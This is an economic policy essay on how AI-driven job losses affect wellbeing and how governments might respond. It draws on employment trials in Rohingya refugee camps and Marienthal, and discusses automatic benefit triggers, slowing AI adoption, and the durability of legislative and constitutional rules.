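### Paid work compared with the same cash

The most direct comparison comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, studied 745 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority who had fled mass killings in Myanmar. Bangladesh does not let them take formal jobs. For eight weeks, chance determined which of three offers each participant received:

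- about $0.60 a week for answering a short survey
- about $5.30 a week for answering the same survey
- about $5.30 a week, on average, for part-time work

The workers walked through their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, on sheets with pictures so that nobody had to read. The work took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. The pay was enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume.

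Hussam and colleagues combined seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and a sense of control, into an index. Compared with the lowest-paid group, work raised the index by 0.21 and cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed, reported fewer days of illness, and did better on memory and arithmetic tests. Cash made people more satisfied with their lives, as it did for the Swedish lottery winners, but did little for their mental health.

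After the eight weeks, 66% of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment to keep working without pay for a while. They had nothing obvious to gain beyond the work itself, although some may have hoped that it would lead to another job. Hussam and colleagues tested that possibility by giving some workers a certificate to show future employers, but the certificate made no difference to their wellbeing.

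The most likely explanation is that workers felt more valuable to their families. The cash group brought home the same money but felt this less strongly, so earning the money seems to have mattered. There was little sign that the benefit came from meeting people or serving the community, two of the usual explanations for why work is good for people.

Hussam and colleagues' study in a refugee camp shows that work can help people in ways that equal pay does not, but the size of the benefit could be very different elsewhere. Refugees in a camp have fewer ways to spend a day than, for example, a bookkeeper in Ohio. The average participant spent about eight waking hours a day on leisure such as napping or sitting idle, and 78% met the study's threshold for depression before it began. The job was also light and lasted only two months, and the employer was undemanding. In a 2021 draft, the researchers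 reported that the benefits were concentrated among men.

### Marienthal in 1931 and 2020

Marienthal, a factory settlement south-east of Vienna, lost its textile mill at the start of the Great Depression, and most families lost their only wage. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described what followed in *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (1933). People had more time to read, but loans from the workers' library roughly halved, even though it had stopped charging for them. Men struggled to say what they had done all day. Women's days stayed more structured because they still ran their households, yet many wanted to return to the mill, and one said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

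The researchers sorted families into four types: unbroken, resigned, despairing and apathetic. Average monthly income fell with each type, from 34 schillings per adult in unbroken families to 19 in apathetic ones (counting each child as a fraction of an adult). Poverty could therefore explain much of the apathy, and without a comparison town the researchers could not separate the effects of losing money from those of losing work.

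In October 2020, the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months in the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner, who studied the programme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), helped design it so that they could measure its effects. They paired 62 people with similar backgrounds and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. After about eight weeks of training, participants got help to find a subsidised job with an ordinary employer. Those who didn't find one could join a new social enterprise and make furniture, tend public gardens or help elderly residents. Participants could refuse the job and keep their benefits, but nobody refused. Werner V., who was 60 and had made more than 600 job applications in three years, went to work on the archives of the local museum.

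Kasy and Lehner compared the two groups in February 2021, when only the early group had jobs. On scales from 0 to 1, the early group scored 0.73 for wellbeing, compared with 0.58 for the late group, and 0.75 for social recognition, compared with 0.62. The early group also scored higher on an index based on Jahoda's later work, which covers structured time, activity, social contact, shared purpose, recognition and freedom from financial strain. The jobs had no clear effect on physical health, depression or anxiety.

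The early group also had more money, about €1,280 a month compared with €890. Kasy and Lehner doubt that this explains such large effects, because cash trials have found small effects, but they had no group that received the extra €390 without a job. Only about 40 people answered the survey. The refugee trial is therefore better evidence that work itself helps, while the Austrian one shows that a rich country can create work that people want. The gains in wellbeing remained a year later when compared with unemployed people in similar towns, although only about a third of that comparison group responded.

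The jobs did not seem to displace other workers. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared, while short-term unemployment stayed close to the level Kasy and Lehner expected based on similar towns. Spending on benefits and employment programmes was €1,092 a month per eligible person, compared with €850 elsewhere.

### Why retirees often do well

Retirees do not work either, and many are content. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) used annual German surveys of the same people to study what happens when unemployed people reach retirement. Their daily lives change little, since they were already at home, but they become much more satisfied. Hetschko and colleagues think this is because other people expect a 55-year-old to work, but not a pensioner.

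British evidence also suggests that unemployment hurts partly because others are working. The economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed men felt less bad if they lived in a region with high unemployment or had a partner who was also out of work. If so, some of the distress would ease as more people stopped working, and today's studies of the unemployed would overstate how unhappy people would be in an economy that needed little human labour.

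Evidence from Marienthal and the refugee camps suggests that joblessness still does some harm when most people share it. Nearly everyone in Marienthal was jobless in 1931, and only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month. But both groups were poor and had not chosen to stop working, whereas most pensioners have a secure income, a lifetime of work behind them and some choice over when they retired. Gabriel's review also emphasizes choice.

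The bookkeeper would have the secure income but not the choice. Most people around her would probably still have jobs, since even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, more than four fifths of cognitive workers are employed. The expectation that adults should work could take a generation to weaken, and it would be hardest on people who lost their jobs early.

### What a payment, a role and a job can each supply

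A payment can provide food, a home, free time and relief from money worries. Finland's trial suggests that it may do more good if people don't have to keep proving they deserve it. Its name may matter too. A 60-year-old who has lost their job might prefer an early pension to an unemployment benefit of the same amount, because being a pensioner is a respectable reason to be at home, though it would be a less convincing one for a 30-year-old.

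A structured week and the sense of being useful seem to require a role that other people recognise, but not a full-time one. The refugees worked about seven and a half hours a week. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues reached a similar figure in 2019 from surveys of more than 70,000 British people. Moving from no paid work to eight hours or less a week went with better mental health, and longer hours added little. People whose health was improving may have been more able to take a job, so the British figure is less reliable than one from an experiment. If it is roughly right, a society could share out a small amount of work and preserve much of the psychological benefit.

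Researchers do not yet know whether the role has to be paid. The refugees' willingness to work without pay suggests it may not, but they had already spent eight weeks as paid workers. A better test would give everyone the same income and offer half of them an unpaid post, such as helping in a school. If the volunteers did as well as paid workers, governments could support care and civic work without turning it into employment. If they did worse, the wage would be part of how people know that others value their work.

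It is also unclear how useful the work must be. A parallel study of the Austrian programme by Hannah Quinz and Jörg Flecker concluded that its benefits depended on purposeful tasks that suited each person's health and circumstances. But in the camps, whether the work served the community seemed to matter little. Furniture makers might feel differently about their work if they knew a robot could do it for a tenth of the cost and the town kept them on out of kindness.

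Voters may want to make support conditional on taking such a role. Korinek and Juelfs's reasoning could justify this if people underrate what work does for them, or if their working also benefits others, for example by making society more stable. But the refugees did not seem to underrate work, and nobody in Marienthal turned down a job. If people take such roles willingly, offering the roles may be enough to secure both kinds of benefit. A requirement could also bring back the checks and penalties whose removal may have helped the Finns.

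Some benefits of employment, such as bargaining power and the training of future senior staff, depend on an employer needing the work. A government-funded social enterprise can teach carpentry and give people a reason to get up, but it gives them little bargaining power, because the government would save money on wages if they went on strike.

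## Can institutions change in time, and should they set the pace?

When Austria's employment service began to offer jobs in Marienthal, it already had offices, staff and records of who was out of work. A government that starts only after AI has displaced people may have none of these. It has to notice the change, decide what to do, and deliver the help. Each step causes its own delay and needs its own remedy. Better statistics, for example, can help a government notice the change sooner, but they will not speed up a vote or repair a benefit office's computers.

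### Noticing, deciding and delivering

Even an ordinary recession takes time to recognise. One began in the United States in December 2007, but the committee of economists that dates American recessions did not announce it until December 2008, after the bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed. Job counts can also be wrong for months. In September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that employers had 911,000 fewer jobs in March than its monthly figures had shown.

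Officials also want to know whether AI is causing job losses. Brookings notes that existing trackers rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations exposed to AI, which don't show that AI was the main reason. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress published in June 2026, would require disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would help only if firms were honest. Some might blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, to impress investors, while others might hide its role to avoid criticism. The requirement also wouldn't cover firms that stop hiring beginners but lay no one off.

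Institutions can take days or decades to decide. In March 2020, Congress passed a huge pandemic relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. AI legislation has moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. But drafting has become quicker. The core of the June draft became a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject.

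The pandemic frightened nearly everyone at once, whereas a slow fall in pay might never seem like an emergency. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points, a figure it describes as a guess, and people blame AI. It also warns that legislators in a crisis use whatever ideas are at hand, which now include bans on data centres and punitive taxes on computing.

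After Congress expanded unemployment benefits in 2020, states struggled to deliver them. New claims rose from just over 200,000 a week to about six million. Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, partly because many state computer systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's old pay, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Self-employed people, whom the states had never covered, had to wait for a new programme, and the Labor Department's inspector general found that the average state took 38 days to make its first payment. AI Frontiers argues that poor labour-market data and payment systems hampered pandemic relief around the world, and that governments should improve them before AI causes a similar surge in claims.

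Entirely new institutions take longer still. President Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in August 1935. The government made small one-off payments from 1937, but monthly pensions began only in January 1940. Some of that delay was deliberate, because the designers wanted workers to pay contributions first, but officials also had to register tens of millions of workers using paper records. Spreading the ownership of capital could take even longer. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, cited in AI Frontiers, expect it to take several decades even under an ambitious plan.

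The AI safety bills before Congress have built-in delays. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, kept doubling every four months, it would grow to about 23 times its starting level during that wait.

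A start date also means little if the regulator has too few staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a proposed check on models before release would have force only if the responsible agency had enough people and tools to keep up with every new model. The paper suggests that government testers might be faster than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

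### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger starts or widens a programme when a measured indicator crosses a set level, without a new vote. It removes the delay in deciding by moving the decision to a calmer time. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a well-known version that would send money to households early in a recession. It fires when:

average unemployment in the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the past year ≥ 0.5 points

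If the lowest average was 3.8%, the trigger fires when the current average reaches 4.3%. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, unemployment in 2030 is only a tenth of a point higher than it would be without AI, so the trigger would not fire. It probably would not fire in their substantial scenario either, where unemployment ends up 0.8 points higher. Spread evenly over the three years after 2027, that increase would be less than 0.3 points a year. A fixed threshold of 4.3% would respond to this slow rise, but American unemployment has been above that level in most years since 1970, so the programme would rarely be off.

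Rules that compare unemployment with its recent past can also end help too soon. Under one version of the federal rule for extending unemployment benefits, a state's rate must be at least 10% higher than in one of the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, states where unemployment stayed high began to fail this test, and Congress let them look back three years instead. If AI pushed a state's unemployment to 8% and kept it there, the extra benefits would stop after about two years.

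Unemployment triggers would not help if pay fell while people kept their jobs, as happens in the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay. A government could therefore add triggers based on pay or the labour share. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Trigger | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises 0.5 points within a year | Silent | Silent if the rise is gradual | Fires |
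| Cognitive workers' pay drops 5% below its earlier trend | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Labour share falls two points within three years | Silent | Fires | Fires |

Only the labour-share trigger would fire in the substantial scenario, but its data arrive late. The American figure comes out quarterly, more than a month after the quarter ends, and statisticians revise it later. A government that averaged four quarters to smooth out noise would be acting on conditions from about eight months earlier. The labour share can also fall for reasons other than AI. It fell by roughly five points in the decade or so after 2000, long before generative AI, and a two-point rule would probably have fired then.

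Average pay can be even more misleading, because it covers only people who still have jobs. In April 2020, average hourly pay in the United States rose 4.7% in a single month, mainly because millions of low-paid workers had lost their jobs. A better trigger would follow the same people over time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta already publishes a measure that compares workers' pay with what they earned a year earlier, but it leaves out anyone who has lost a job in between. Inflation can also cause false alarms. Prices have recently risen faster than American wages, so a trigger based on what pay can buy might already be close to activating.

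The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when unemployment rose partly because more people were looking for work, and no recession followed. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the rule triggers. If it starts wage insurance, the government spends some money on people who have taken lower-paid jobs and probably need it anyway. If it restricts AI, patients or small firms could lose useful tools. A government could therefore let any one indicator start the cheaper forms of help, and require two or three to agree before it did anything drastic.

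Triggers could apply to companies as well. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that AI developers commit now to share profits and compensate displaced workers if unemployment reaches a set level. Companies might accept this more readily than an immediate tax, since they would pay nothing if unemployment stayed below that level. But if the commitment covered only job losses caused by AI, every payment could lead to a dispute over whether AI was the cause.

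Legislators can also cancel a trigger when it starts to hurt. A 1997 law required automatic cuts to doctors' fees under Medicare, the American health programme for older people, whenever spending grew too fast. Congress postponed the cuts 17 times between 2003 and 2014 and repealed the law's formula in 2015. Doctors were well organised, and the cuts hurt them directly. A trigger that raised taxes on AI companies would face similar pressure, while one that only paid benefits might last longer.

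### The case for slowing AI down

If institutions cannot move faster, governments could slow the spread of AI. Leicht argues that automation should not advance faster than society can handle.

Suppose AI will displace three million people, and a country can help 500,000 a year find new work. If the losses are spread evenly over three years, a million people need help each year, and 1.5 million are still waiting for it at the end. If the same technology displaces the same number of people evenly over six years, nobody has to wait.

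Leicht's main reason for caution is that he expects support to decay slowly under full automation, leaving few early signs for a trigger to detect. He also thinks people deserve a say in how fast they lose their leverage. A planned slowdown may be better than an unplanned one, because angry voters could otherwise ban AI where it would do a lot of good.

Leicht would slow automation selectively, by requiring human involvement only where people add something and by supporting tools that make workers productive enough to compete with full automation. Brookings' "brakes" have a similar purpose. Some proposed state laws would make employers assess the effects of automation before they change people's jobs. Others would ban replacing teachers, media workers or lorry drivers with AI. A 2024 California law requires human judgement in certain sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer covers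 a treatment, and politically varied states have copied it. These laws are mainly meant to protect patients and consumers, but they also keep some people in work.

Brookings observes that the difficulty of reorganising firms, rather than regulation or workers' bargaining power, has mostly held back job losses so far. Nobody created that difficulty to protect jobs, and AI agents could reduce it.

China is the usual example of a government that deliberately sets the pace. It has held back driverless taxis partly to protect drivers' jobs, though Shapiro gives no figures for this in The Ideas Letter, and safety could also explain some of the caution. The restraint is only partial, since Baidu, one of the main operators, reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Still, a government that licenses taxis city by city can plausibly slow automation in that trade without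 slowing it everywhere. Shapiro wants democracies to phase in AI in a similar way in health care, education and justice.

The SAFE AI Act would go further and let a federal agency limit how fast AI improves. The agency could require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", as Hashim and colleagues report, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. It could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill is about dangerous models rather than jobs, but such a limit would give every institution more time to adapt. It would delay useful abilities as well as harmful ones, whereas a rule on driverless taxis affects only taxis.

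### What slowing down would cost

The obvious cost of a general slowdown is lost output. Suppose AI will eventually raise GDP by 8.3%, as it does by 2030 in the substantial scenario, and a rule delays the whole rise by a year. The country loses 8.3% of one year's GDP. Paying $50,000 to each of the roughly 1.4 million additional unemployed people in that scenario would cost about 0.2% of GDP. If money could make up for what those people lost, a general slowdown would be a much more expensive way to help them than paying them.

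Workers might reasonably see it differently. In the substantial scenario, labour income rises by only about 0.8% of GDP, so owners of capital would bear about nine tenths of the cost of the delay. The calculation also leaves out losses that money cannot replace, such as political influence, and assumes that the government could collect and deliver the payments in time. The case for a general slowdown therefore depends on harms that are hard to compensate or reverse. Where the main harm is lost pay, a faster benefit system would be far cheaper than a slowdown.

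A country that slows down alone may also lose the work it wanted to protect. If Illinois made its law firms draft every contract without AI, clients could send the drafting to a firm in Dublin that uses it, and Illinois would lose both the jobs and the taxes. Taxi rides and hospital night shifts cannot move abroad, so slowing AI adoption works best for services that people have to receive in person. For work that can move, a large market could make access conditional on meeting its rules, as Shapiro suggests for taxes. Leicht considers foreign competition one of the strongest reasons an attempt to halt AI research would fail, and would rather not slow AI progress wherever institutions can catch up.

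Rules that slow change can also protect the wrong people. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* warns that licences and rules about who may perform a task can shield established professionals from newcomers. For example, a nurse might safely do some of a doctor's work with AI's help, but a rule reserving that work for doctors would prevent this even if patients would benefit.

Organised workers are better placed to win such rules. American dockworkers secured limits on port automation in a six-year contract after a strike in 2024. Earlier Brookings research found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to a union. If each occupation had to negotiate its own limits on automation, customer service staff would probably get less protection than dockworkers or doctors, although AI threatens their jobs more. A general rule, such as required notice before any large automation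 project, would spread the protection more evenly.

### Rules that last and rules that can change

Even a government that acts in time has to decide how hard its rules should be to change. Legislators may drop an easily repealed protection just when people need it, but one that is nearly impossible to repeal could still bind people in 2050 to a mistake made in 2027.

A sunset clause makes a law easy to correct by ending it on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June draft used one for its most controversial part, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. The ban would have ended after three years, to force Congress to stay engaged, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). But federal duties to publish safety information and undergo independent audits would also have lapsed after three years, as ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA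 Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains. The newer bills would not override stronger state laws.

Sunset clauses suit restrictions better than benefits, because the easiest thing for a divided legislature to do is nothing. In 2021, Congress expanded payments to families with children for one year and then failed to extend them. Child poverty, on a measure that counts such payments, rose from 5.2% in 2021 to 12.4% in 2022, as this and other pandemic support ended. If the law had required a vote to end the expanded payments, they would have continued when Congress failed to act.

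Trial programmes can show what works before a government commits to it, and good results can make a programme harder to abolish. In 1997, Mexico introduced Progresa, which paid poor families whose children attended school and health checks. Officials randomly chose which of 506 villages would start first, and the others joined about two years later. The early results were good, and the programme survived when the opposition won the presidency in 2000. It lasted until 2019, when a new president replaced it despite the evidence. A staggered start is especially useful when time is short, because the government can expand a programme while still learning from it, instead of waiting for a trial to finish when the economy may already have changed.

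Independent review lets a rule last while its details change. Britain's Low Pay Commission, created in 1997, draws its members from employers' organisations, workers' organisations and independent experts. Each year it studies the effects of the minimum wage and recommends a new rate, which the government usually accepts. The rate rose from £3.60 an hour in 1999 to £12.21 in 2025, under governments of both main parties. A similar body could review the level of a basic income or the thresholds of a trigger.

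Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a related argument about AI safety. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, says of AI rules that "freezing them in place won't work". He favours competing private verifiers who answer for real-world results. They can update their tests faster than Congress can amend a law, but they may go easy on developers who choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as built to adapt and as a minimum that states can exceed.

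Constitutional guarantees are the hardest rules to change. They have protected Alaska's oil fund better than ordinary law protected the dividend paid from it, but they can also make mistakes hard to correct. The Illinois constitution of 1970 forbids the state from reducing its employees' pensions. A 1989 law then gave retirees a compounded 3% increase every year, so a pension of $40,000 reaches about $80,000 after 24 years even if prices barely rise. Legislators tried to reduce the increases in 2013 because the pension funds were badly short of money, but the state's supreme court blocked them.

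A constitutional guarantee of $12,000 a year for everyone would lose value relative to the average income as incomes rose. The payment is about 13% of American GDP per person, and that share would halve if GDP per person doubled. Guaranteeing a share of national income would avoid this, but a share that seemed affordable in 2027 might later leave too little for hospitals. It may be safer for a constitution to guarantee some minimum income and leave the amount to ordinary law and independent review.

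Property rights can also make an arrangement last. AI Frontiers argues that a basic income needs continuing political support, while shares become property that people keep. But courts protect large holdings as firmly as small ones, so if a few owners acquired most of the economy's capital before any plan to spread it took effect, their position would be hard to undo. This is an example of lock-in, in which an arrangement becomes so entrenched that those it harms can no longer change it.

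How hard a mistake would be to reverse is a better guide to what a constitution should protect than how large the mistake would be. A basic income that is too generous could waste a lot of money, but the next parliament can cut it. If a government weakened elections or the courts, people would lose the means of correcting that mistake and every later one. Elections, independent courts and the right to organise therefore have the strongest claim to constitutional protection, while tax rates, benefit levels and limits on particular uses of AI should stay easier to revise.

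Such protection has to start early, because amending a constitution can take far longer than passing a law. In the United States, 38 of the 50 states have to ratify an amendment. In 1971, they took 100 days to ratify the one that lowered the voting age to 18, which few people opposed. In 1972, Congress sent them the Equal Rights Amendment, which would guarantee equal rights regardless of sex, and it is still not officially part of the Constitution.
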